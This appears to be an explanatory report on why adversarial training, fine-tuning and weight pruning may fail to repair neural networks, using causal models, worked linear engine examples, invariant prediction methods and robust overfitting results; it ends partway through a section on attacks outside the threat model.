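# Why adversarial training, fine-tuning and weight pruning often fail to repair neural networks in general

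## What it means to repair a neural network, and what the critics claim

Neural network repair is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it stops making a known kind of error while keeping its other behaviour. Engineers use it when they find that a network already in use fails on some class of inputs. For example, a classifier might misread handwritten digits in fog, or a collision-avoidance system might advise a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft. The usual remedies are adversarial training, fine-tuning and weight pruning. Vares and Johnson (2025) argue in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* that these remedies address statistical correlations rather than causes, and that the resulting fixes often fail to generalise.

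### Networks, failures and repair problems

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a classifier, the last layer has one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the predicted label. Training sets the weights. It starts from more or less random values, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct label on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

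*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses the image classifier SqueezeNet as its example. SqueezeNet is small by current standards but still has 727,626 parameters in 18 layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it is 93.6% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but only 18% accurate on a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong. The network misclassified a fox squirrel in one of these photographs as a sea lion, with 99% confidence.

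In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a comparable error back to the line that produced it, because each statement depends on definite other statements. Errors in a neural network can't be traced this way. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, point out that a wrong decision can easily be the joint result of all the neurons, and that holding all of them responsible is unhelpful. A single weight can also affect the output in more than one way. Sotoudeh and Thakur show this with a toy network with one input and three hidden neurons, whose output is a line with a few bends. Doubling one weight changes the slope of the last segment and also moves its start from 1 to 0.5, so inputs between 0.5 and 1 no longer belong to the neighbouring segment. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, conclude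 more generally that changing only a few weights does not limit how much the network's behaviour changes.

A repair problem therefore specifies behaviour and leaves open which weights to change. It consists of a network M and a repair set, a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ on which M fails, together with the correct outputs y₁, …, yₙ. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for a new network M′ such that M′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every input in the repair set, and M′ disagrees with M as little as possible on the data that needs no repair. Some researchers keep the second aim but start from a property instead of a list. Sun and colleagues, for instance, look for a network whose favourable predictions differ by no more than 1% between men and women, or for one without a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

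Either aim is easy to meet alone. A lookup table added to the network would correct the repair set, and leaving M unchanged would preserve its other behavior. The problem is hard because the repair set is only a sample of the failures, and engineers want M′ to be right on those they have not found yet. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also require M′ to correctly classify inputs that resemble those in the repair set.

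### Measuring a repair

A classifier might get 900 of 1,000 test inputs right before a repair. Suppose the repair corrects 60 of the 100 errors but makes 27 of the 900 correct predictions wrong. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong predictions that are now right, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The drawdown is the loss of accuracy on inputs that the network previously handled correctly, here 27 out of 900, or 3%. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that went from right to wrong, here 27 out of 1,000, or 2.7%. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93.3%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the 27 new errors.

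Researchers compute these numbers in different ways. Sotoudeh and Thakur define drawdown as the drop in accuracy on a separate set of inputs unlike the failures, so new successes can cancel new errors. The negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines for comparing an old model with its replacement, counts only the new errors. It is still used, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes applying it to new versions of language models. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025), You, Mo and colleagues give a formula for the repair rate that divides by all test inputs, but they report rates above 20% for a network that was wrong on only about 2% of them. Their figures must be shares of the errors, and this report uses "repair rate" in that sense.

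### The three conventional methods

Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause errors, paired with the correct labels. At each step, the algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration within an allowed set, such as tiny changes to the pixels, and the weights are then adjusted so that the network labels the altered input correctly.

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller dataset, usually the failures and their corrections. It takes less computation than training from scratch and does not need the original data, which may be private or lost. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that it increases the risk of drawdown.

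Weight pruning sets selected weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, on the assumption that they contain the fault. Choosing them requires fault localisation, which ranks weights or neurons by how much they seem to contribute to the failure.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) follows a common division of the field into data-driven and model-internal repair. Adversarial training and fine-tuning are data-driven, since the engineer chooses examples and training determines the weights. Pruning is model-internal, because the engineer (or an algorithm) directly chooses which parameters to remove.

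### Spurious features and interventions

Suppose a network has to tell from a photograph whether it is raining. It is raining in most of the training photographs that show an open umbrella, so a network that labels any photograph with an umbrella "rainy" scores well on them. But it mislabels a photograph of someone using an umbrella as a sunshade. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, use this example to explain what they call a spurious correlation. The umbrella is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

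A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It is a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its direct causes and from noise, and three equations are enough here:

- weather = noise
- umbrella = f(weather, noise)
- photograph = g(weather, umbrella, noise)

The correct label is the day's weather. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, and people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Umbrellas then appear on 34 days, 27 of them rainy, so the probability of rain given an open umbrella is 27/34, or about 79%. Handing everyone an open umbrella every morning is an intervention, written do(umbrella = open). It sets a variable from outside, replacing the value its own equation would have produced, and leaves the other equations alone. The probability of rain under this intervention is still 30%, because umbrellas do not cause rain.

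Observational data is enough to estimate the first number, but estimating the second requires an experiment or a causal model. One use of such a model is to predict the effects of interventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Ordinarily trained networks learn from observational data, and they lose accuracy when someone intervenes on an effect of the label, as the umbrella is an effect of the weather. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) found in its experiments that the more a network's internal representation of the label depended on the label's effects, the more accuracy the network lost under such interventions.

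A correlation can also come from a common cause, or confounder. Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, give the example of retired people, who have more time to exercise and are also more likely to get cancer because they are older. Exercise and cancer are therefore correlated in the data, although neither causes the other.

Interventions also help identify which errors a spurious feature causes. Yang and colleagues started with questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For each suspected spurious feature, they generated ten pictures with it and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the feature was present. On the original pictures from the 124 remaining cases, none of the 15 models they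 tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The controlled comparisons matter because a fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is, by itself, weak evidence that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a model that mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal, and one that correctly named a water ouzel because of the water around it.

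### The claim and its citations

In a paper for a 2025 workshop on causality in software engineering, Vares and Johnson list three limitations of conventional repair: it relies on statistical correlations, it generalises poorly across domains, and it lacks interpretability, so an engineer cannot tell what a fix did or why it worked. They say that adversarial training, fine-tuning and weight pruning "primarily rely on statistical correlations rather than ..." and often produce fixes that do not generalise. They propose using causal inference to separate spurious correlations from genuine dependencies, then directing the repair at what that analysis finds.

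The umbrella example illustrates the critics' argument. An engineer fine-tunes the network on a few hundred photographs of people with umbrellas in sunshine. The errors on those photographs disappear, perhaps because the network now treats an umbrella together with a blue sky as a sign of dry weather. If so, the network still associates umbrellas with rain except under a blue sky, and the error will return when a picture shows an umbrella on a dry evening. Whether real repairs behave this way has to be tested. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also objects that training-based fixes may inherit biases from correlated data, and that fixes applied when the model is used adjust the output without changing the underlying association.

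Vares and Johnson cite two papers for the reliance on correlations, but these do not fully support the claim. Tang and colleagues study datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. They trace a bias towards those classes to momentum, the running average of past updates that most training algorithms use, but they do not examine the repair of a trained network. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trace the vulnerability of networks under attack to correlations between the label and the "style" of an image, meaning whatever in it is irrelevant to the label. That supports a claim about ordinary training. But Zhang and colleagues also remark, with some surprise, that the defence they derive from their causal analysis is close in spirit to existing adversarial training, which makes their paper hard to use as evidence against adversarial training.

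Vares and Johnson support the charge of poor generalisation across domains by citing Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose *Where and How to Attack?* presents an attack called CADE and no repair method. For lack of interpretability, they cite Sun and colleagues, who propose a causal repair method called CARE. Sun and colleagues do describe networks as black boxes, and they say that the usual gradient-based way of locating faulty neurons, which measures how much a small change to a neuron would alter the output, draws on statistical correlations. The sentence that names adversarial training, fine-tuning and weight pruning has no citation. Vares and Johnson also state that quantitative comparison is outside the scope of their short paper, and their one table lists the limitations of causal methods without measuring those methods against conventional ones. Their claim is best read as a hypothesis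 with a plausible mechanism.

### Four things "the fix generalises" can mean

Engineers may expect a fix to hold for new inputs that fail in the same way. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images; an engineer repairs it with some foggy digits and tests it on others. What counts as "the same failure" depends on the definition. Fu and Li promise correct behaviour on other faulty inputs in the same linear region, which is a patch of input space where a ReLU network acts as one linear function. Such a patch can be very small.

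A larger demand is that the fix should also help against new kinds of failure or attack. Cai and colleagues tested this with networks that read a pendulum's angle from images of the pendulum, a light and a shadow. An adversarially trained network got 0.3% of images wrong when they contained small pixel changes designed to fool an ordinary network, but 96.3% wrong when the shadow's length was altered. Flaws in the generated images may explain part of that gap, because the network still got 72.8% wrong when the light and its shadow moved together, a change the researchers' theory treats as harmless. Other results are more encouraging. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairs aimed at one attack gave partial protection against others. When Yang and colleagues used conventional fine-tuning on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with generated pictures covering some of the spurious correlations they studied,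 its accuracy on correlations absent from the fine-tuning rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though its overall performance fell by 14%.

In a new domain, the task stays the same but the surroundings change. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained or repaired on and the data it later receives. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, worked with photographs from fixed wildlife cameras and found that classifiers trained at some locations did poorly at others. In their best-known example, recognition systems identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. A repair generalises in this sense if an engineer can make it with pictures from one location and rely on it at another. Vares and Johnson speak of domains, but the paper they cite for the point tests a new kind of attack.

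Finally, a fix may not survive further training. Deployed networks receive updates, and each update changes weights on which an earlier repair may depend, so a fix that passes every test at release could be lost later. Fu and Li observe that with most methods, repairing a new faulty input can undo the repair of an old one.

### Two meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" is also ambiguous in this literature. It can refer to a relation in the world between the things a picture shows and the label it should have. In this sense, weather is causal for the label "rainy" and umbrellas are not, even if a network uses umbrellas to predict the label. The causal models of Cai and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of relation, because they represent how images and labels come about.

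It can also refer to a relation inside the network, between a neuron and the output. Sun and colleagues treat the network as a structural causal model, with neurons as the variables and the layer computations as the equations. An intervention fixes a neuron's value and runs the rest of the network as usual. They measure the neuron's average causal effect on the output. For a neuron x that is either on (1) or off (0) and an output y, this is E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)], the average output with the neuron on minus the average output with it off.

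A single neuron can have one of the two relations without the other. For example, a neuron that responds to umbrellas may have a large effect on the answer "rainy", which makes it causal inside the network, even though umbrellas have no effect on the weather. Vares and Johnson sort causal repair methods into feature-level interventions, which deal with how outputs depend on inputs, and neuron-level interventions, which alter the network's internals. They list the method of Sun and colleagues under both.

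## A linear example of a repair that leaves the cause in place

A small enough model lets anyone check the critics' argument by hand. Cai and colleagues use a linear one to explain why attacks on networks succeed, and it works just as well for repairs. It has four variables, each with its own equation:

- x₁ = noise
- y = a·x₁ + noise of variance p
- x₃ = noise
- x₂ = b·x₃ + c·y + noise of variance q

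The noise terms are independent and normally distributed around zero. The task is to predict y from the other three variables. Of these, only x₁ causes y. x₂ is an effect of y, and x₃ is a co-parent of y, meaning that it also causes x₂.

The variables in Cai and colleagues' example are abstract, but they could describe an engine. Let y be the engine's temperature, x₁ its load, x₂ the voltage from a temperature sensor, and x₃ a disturbance in the supply voltage that the electronics record separately. Each variable is a deviation from its average, in suitable units.

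### What training does with the sensor

The predictor is a single neuron without the non-linear step: ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Training looks for the weights with the lowest mean squared error, the average of (y − ŷ)². With unlimited data, these are

- w₁ = aq / (q + c²p)
- w₂ = cp / (q + c²p)
- w₃ = −bcp / (q + c²p)

The formulas follow from combining two estimates of the temperature. The first is a·x₁, which comes from the load and has error variance p. The second comes from subtracting the disturbance b·x₃ from the sensor voltage and dividing by c, and it has error variance q/c². The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, and multiplying out gives the three weights above.

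The sensor reading x₂ gets a weight because it carries information about the part of the temperature that the load does not explain. The disturbance x₃ is unrelated to the temperature, but it also gets a weight because subtracting it removes its effect from the sensor reading. The calculation uses only variances and correlations, so it does not take into account that the sensor responds to the temperature rather than causing it.

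When a, b, c and all the variances equal 1, the weights are (1/2, 1/2, −1/2). The prediction is then off by half the difference between the noise in y and the noise in x₂, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The causal predictor, with weights (1, 0, 0), is off by the noise in y, so its mean squared error is 1. Using the sensor therefore halves the mean squared error on data like the training data.

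Then a mechanic fits a different sensor, whose voltage falls as the engine gets hotter. This changes c from 1 to −1 and nothing else. The trained predictor now misses by x₁ plus 1.5 times the noise in y minus 0.5 times the noise in x₂, so its error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Predicting the average temperature every time would give an error of 2. The causal predictor still has an error of 1.

A smaller change would not have caused this harm, because the trained weights beat the causal predictor for every value of c between about 0.38 and 2.62. A somewhat weaker or stronger sensor is therefore no reason for a repair. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, proves a similar result for a classifier with two binary inputs, a stable one and a "shortcut" whose reliability varies. With Li's example settings, the stable input matches the label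 in 77.5% of cases and the shortcut in 90% of the training cases, so the trained classifier relies on the shortcut. In a new domain, the classifier still does better than the stable input would if the shortcut is right 85% of the time, but it does worse than chance if the shortcut is right only 35% of the time. Evidence that a network relies on a spurious feature is therefore not enough to show that it will fail.

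### Which changes do damage

Cai and colleagues generalise the example in two propositions. According to Proposition 1, the best prediction of y from all the other variables needs only the Markov blanket of y, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the engine, the blanket consists of all three inputs. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) reports that in clinical prediction, some researchers select the predictors in the blanket and others keep only the causes of the outcome.

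By Proposition 2, changing how an effect of y is produced also changes the distribution of y given the other variables, so a network that has learned the old distribution is now wrong. Intervening on a co-parent that is not itself an effect of y leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the distribution of y given everything else is proportional to the product of y's own equation and the equations of its effects. Replacing the equation for x₂ changes this distribution because that equation contains y, while the equation for x₃ does not contain y and cancels out.

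Suppose the supply disturbance in the engine rises by 2. The sensor voltage also rises by 2, which adds 1 to the prediction, and the weight on x₃ subtracts 1, so the prediction does not change. An attacker who raised the recorded value of x₃ by 2 and left the voltage alone would shift the prediction by −1, but the engine would not produce that combination of values. Cai and colleagues tested interventions on synthetic data with eight variables. Intervening on the co-parent did not change the predictions of a linear model or a small neural network, while intervening on a single effect of y caused large errors, even after adversarial training.

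The protection for co-parents depends on the predictor matching the true distribution of y given its inputs. A repair that changes the weights so that the predictor no longer matches this distribution can remove that protection.

### Four repairs of the same fault

The table gives the mean squared error of each repaired predictor with the old sensor (c = 1) and with the new one (c = −1). The noise in x₂ has variance 1 in both columns.

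| Repair | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Error, old sensor | Error, new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Retrain on engines with the new sensor | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrain on engines with a noisier old sensor | 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| Prune x₂ | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Retrain on equal parts old and new | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining on engines with the new sensor is the repair the critics have in mind. The error on those engines falls from 3.5 to 0.5, and an engineer who tested only them would think the repair had worked. But the predictor relies on the sensor as much as before, with the sign reversed, and the error on engines with the old sensor rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

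Suppose the engineer has no engines with the new sensor, and retrains on some whose old-style sensors are unusually noisy, with q = 9. The sensor is now a poor guide to the temperature, so its weight drops to 0.1. The retrained predictor has an error of 1.26 with the reversed sensor. Retraining has removed most of the extra error that the reversed sensor caused, even though the repair data contained no reversed sensors and nobody did any causal analysis. However, the error on ordinary engines rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A repair can therefore reduce a failure that it did not target, if the repair data happen to weaken the same correlation.

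Pruning x₂ removes the input that went wrong and lowers the error with the new sensor to 1.5, but it triples the error with the old one. The weight on x₃ had been cancelling the supply disturbance in the sensor reading, and without that reading it only adds the disturbance to the prediction. A rise of 4 in the disturbance, which would have had no effect before the pruning, now puts the prediction off by a further 2 and raises the error to 5.5.

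Retraining the two remaining weights solves the problem, even on data from the old sensor alone. Without the sensor reading, x₃ is useless for predicting the temperature, so its weight goes to zero, leaving the causal predictor. Choosing which weight to prune is difficult, however, because all three are the same size. An engineer who removed x₁ instead and retrained would get (0, 2/3, −2/3), which depends entirely on the sensor.

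Retraining on equal parts of old and new data also gives the causal predictor. The voltage rises with temperature in half the engines and falls in the other half, so it is uncorrelated with temperature across the whole set, and training gives it no weight. This retraining uses ordinary least squares, the same method that produced the fault, and needs no causal model. When such a repair fails, the reason may therefore be the repair data rather than the training method. These methods are correlational, as their critics say, but a correlational method can find the causal predictor if the data remove the misleading correlation.

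That success depends on the mix of sensors in the repair data and on the predictor being linear. If only 10% of the engines have the new sensor, the weights come out at about (0.73, 0.34, −0.34), and the error with the new sensor is still 2.28. A flexible network trained on the balanced data could use the load to infer which sensor an engine probably has. For example, if the load is 3 and the sensor reading is −3.5 after subtracting the disturbance, the sign of the reading suggests a reversed sensor. The best prediction is then about 3.25, slightly better than the causal predictor's 3. Such a network would still depend on the sensor, much as the repaired weather classifier might treat an umbrella under a blue sky as an exception.

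### What one distribution cannot identify

With data from the old sensor only, no training method could have found the causal predictor without further assumptions. Consider a different system, in which x₁ and x₃ are as before and the other equations are

- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + noise of variance 2
- y = x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₃/2 + noise of variance 1/2

In this second system, the voltage heats the engine. Its four variables have exactly the same joint distribution as in the original system with all constants set to 1, so no amount of data from this distribution is enough to distinguish the two systems. In the second system, the causal weights are (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), so they need no repair. An engineer knows from outside the data that sensors do not heat engines.

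The second system depends on a coincidence. The disturbance x₃ lowers the temperature by half a unit directly and raises it by half a unit through x₂, so the two effects cancel exactly. A common assumption rules out such coincidences and would eliminate this system. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) mentions other clues to causal direction within a single dataset, such as noise that is not normally distributed, but the original system has normal noise. A third system, in which the temperature causes the load, fits the same data without any coincidence. In it, y is pure noise of variance 2, and x₁ = y/2 + noise of variance 1/2. The data therefore don't show whether x₁, the input that the causal predictor keeps, is a cause of the temperature.

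### Invariant prediction

Data from several environments can settle some of these questions, provided the analyst knows which environment each example came from. An environment is a set of conditions, such as one fleet of engines. Peters and colleagues start from the fact that a regression of y on all its direct causes has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on y.

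Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs for this property. It identifies as causes only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the probability of identifying a false cause is also at most 5%. With one environment, the empty subset passes automatically, so the method identifies no causes.

We can treat the old and new sensors as two environments. Each of the four subsets containing x₂ fails because the coefficient of x₂ changes sign. The other four pass, including the empty subset, since the temperature has the same distribution in both fleets. No input appears in all four passing subsets, so the method identifies no cause, although it has shown that x₂ is not one. Peters and colleagues point out that interventions on effects of y can only rule out those effects as causes.

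If we add a third fleet with more varied loads, where x₁ has a variance of 4, the variance of the temperature rises from 2 to 5. The empty subset therefore fails, and so does x₃ alone. Only subsets containing x₁ pass, so the method identifies the load as a cause. One well-placed intervention is sometimes enough to identify all the causes of y. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normal noise, a separate intervention on every variable other than y is always enough.

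Pooling the two fleets in equal parts produced the causal predictor, but it discarded the record of which engine had which sensor. The engineer could not tell from the pooled data that the new weights are the causal ones.

The method becomes slow with many inputs, because three inputs have eight subsets and thirty have over a billion. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Finding the best ordinary linear predictor, by contrast, takes only routine arithmetic. The paper also gives an efficient method for problems with additional structure.

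### Invariant risk minimisation and its failures

Testing subsets makes little sense when the inputs are pixels, because no single pixel causes anything interesting. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) aimed to adapt the approach to neural networks by looking for an internal representation of the input for which the same final layer works best in every environment. A representation of a cow's shape should satisfy this, while a representation of the grass behind it should not, because the link between cows and grass varies from place to place.

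Solving that problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. For each environment, the penalty measures how quickly the error would change if all the network's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the error, which for a linear predictor with squared error means that the average of ŷ·y equals the average of ŷ² in that environment.

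The example that motivates invariant risk minimisation closely resembles the engine example, with a cause, a target and an effect, but the noise in y itself varies between environments. Invariant causal prediction fails on it because even the regression on the true cause has a different error distribution in each environment. Invariant risk minimisation can handle this because it compares only the best predictions.

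Its advantage over pooling appears when the repair data weaken a correlation without reversing it. Suppose the engineer has one fleet with c = 1 and another with a less sensitive sensor, c = 1/2. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives the weights (2/3, 4/9, −4/9), whose error with the reversed sensor is 2.89, not much better than before. Unlike these weights, the causal predictor passes the rescaling test in both fleets.

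The predictor (0, 2/3, −2/3) also passes the test, even though it ignores the load. Its errors in the two fleets are 2/3 and 4/3, which average 1, the same as the causal predictor's average, so the method does not favor either one. With the reversed sensor, this predictor's error is 6. Adding a third fleet with any other value of c breaks the tie, because every predictor that uses the sensor then fails the test in at least one fleet, and the causal predictor has the lowest error of those that remain.

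Three environments are enough for the three inputs here, but larger models can need more. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that their method works for linear models if the number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They offer no comparable proof for non-linear networks.

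*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization recovers the ideal invariant predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise its solution relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the ideal one. Photographs probably have far more varying features than the number of environments available to any engineer.

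Their non-linear result is worse. There is always a network that nearly minimises the penalised error and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments, but gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained network on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, but it does mean that a low penalty on the training environments is no guarantee of how a network will behave in distant ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several proposed alternatives to the penalty.

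Optimisation is a further problem. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a synthetic regression task on which the ideal invariant predictor has a test error of 0.46, compared with 1.37 for ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation reached 0.62 or 1.00, depending on which of two methods was used to enforce its constraint. A related objective from the same paper matched the ideal 0.46 with one of those methods.

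More environments help only if they vary the relevant factors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can otherwise look invariant. Suppose two engine fleets have the same old sensor, but the load variance is 1 in one and 4 in the other. The variance of the load, x₁, does not appear in the formulas for the weights, so the faulty predictor (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) is the best one in both fleets. It passes the rescaling test and has half the causal predictor's error, so invariant risk minimisation would choose it. Invariant causal prediction would still correctly name the load as the only cause it can identify, because it names only the variables that all the passing subsets share. To repair the sensor fault with invariant risk minimisation, the engineer would have to suspect the sensor already or be lucky in the choice of fleets.

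### Whether the causal predictor is the right target

The causal predictor ignores the sensor, which doubles the error on the old engines. Gu and colleagues make the same point with pictures of cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant predictor drops the background because its reliability varies. This is the safest choice if the background might never match the animal, but it may reduce accuracy wherever the background matches more than half the time. Their method has a setting that moves gradually from the pooled least-squares solution to the causal one, so an engineer who expects moderate changes can keep some of the sensor's benefit.

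Photographs raise a more basic difficulty because they are effects of what they show, which is how Cai and colleagues model images. In the engine, one input causes the target, so a repair can aim to use that input alone. An image classifier restricted to causes of the label would have no pixels to use. A more realistic aim is a predictor that uses the stable effects of the label, such as an animal's shape, and ignores the effects and associations that vary. The direction of causation alone does not separate stable effects from unstable ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" partly because a feature that the label causes is not spuriously correlated with it, even if the relation changes from place to place.

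## Adversarial training: protection tied to the attacks and data used

Adversarial training prepares a network for altered inputs. Whether it would help the engine with the replaced sensor depends on which alterations the engineer includes, because training never measures the network's errors on any others.

### One training step

The engineer starts with a threat model, an assumption about how an attacker can change an input. For images, the attacker is usually assumed to be able to add any perturbation δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most some budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

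Training then looks for the weights θ that achieve

- min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

where f is the network, ℓ is its error on one example, and the sum runs over the N training examples. This is the form given by Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, who credit it to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues.

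The inner maximum is hard to find exactly in a deep network, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD calculates how the error would change with each input value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error. It then pulls back any value that is too far from the original. After several rounds, training adjusts the weights as usual, using the perturbed input and the original label. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses ten rounds and estimates that this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

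As an example of one adversarial training step, suppose the engine has a load of 1, a sensor voltage of 2, a supply disturbance of 0.5 and a true temperature of 1.4. The trained weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) give a prediction of 1.25, which is 0.15 too low. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the load and the voltage by 0.1 each and raises the recorded disturbance by 0.1. The prediction drops to 1.10, and the error doubles to 0.30. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 then changes the weights to about (0.53, 0.56, −0.48), and the error on the perturbed input falls to 0.16.

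If this engine had the reversed sensor, its voltage would be −0.8 instead of 2, a change of 2.8, or 28 times the budget. The objective measures only errors on inputs within ε of a training example, so two networks that agree on all those inputs get the same score, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. Training also affects the network's behaviour outside the allowed set, since the same weights produce all its outputs, but the objective does not determine whether that effect is good or bad.

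A popular variant called TRADES takes the ordinary error on the unaltered input and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for the altered and unaltered versions differ. It uses the same allowed set, so it has the same limitation.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attack has altered within a stated threat model. It can be high on the training images and much lower on new images of the same kind, even when the attack is the same. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described what they called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. When Wei and colleagues trained a network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its robust accuracy on test images peaked at pass 108. The decline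 is worse with a perturbation budget of 8/255 than with one of 2/255.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. A wheel, for example, is evidence for both "car" and "truck". Early in training, responding to wheels reduces the error on attacked pictures of cars, because wheels rule out frogs and birds. Once the error is small, more of what remains comes from wheels raising the score for "truck", so further training reduces the network's use of wheels. The network is then left with features specific to one class, which are not enough to resist attacks on new images.

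To test this, they measured how much each pair of classes relied on the same features when the network classified attacked images. The overlap grew until the peak and shrank afterwards. In one picture of a car, the network from the peak responded to the whole car, including its wheels, while the final network responded only to the roof and misclassified the attacked picture. These results only compare stages of training, so they don't establish that losing the shared features caused the decline.

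Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, point to particular training images instead. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks, using six variants of adversarial training with ten random starting points each. They looked for training images that all 60 networks of a given design misclassified under attack, even at the pass through the training data where each network's robust accuracy was highest. They found 8,979 such images for the smallest design, MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 for the largest. Since the larger networks could classify most of these images correctly under attack, bad labels or corrupted pictures cannot be the main reason for the failures.

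Lee and Chung argue that a network forced to fit images it cannot learn memorises their noise, which interferes with what it has learned from other images. They prove this for a two-layer network trained to imitate a larger, robust network, called the teacher. The smaller network memorises noise if the teacher is confident about the images the smaller network cannot learn, but not if the teacher is unsure about them. The proof assumes that the smaller network cannot represent the feature that identifies those images.

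The two explanations are compatible, and both account for the benefit of softer labels, such as "80% car, 15% truck". Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with such labels. Lee and Chung warn that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. An engineer repairing a network needs a separate set of attacked inputs to decide when to stop training, because robust accuracy on the repair set is a poor guide.

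### Attacks outside the threat model

A perturbation can be small by one norm and large by another. The guide to robust generalisation trains its networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so no colour value can change by more than 4 out of 255. It also tests them with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which is enough to change four colour values from zero to full brightness.

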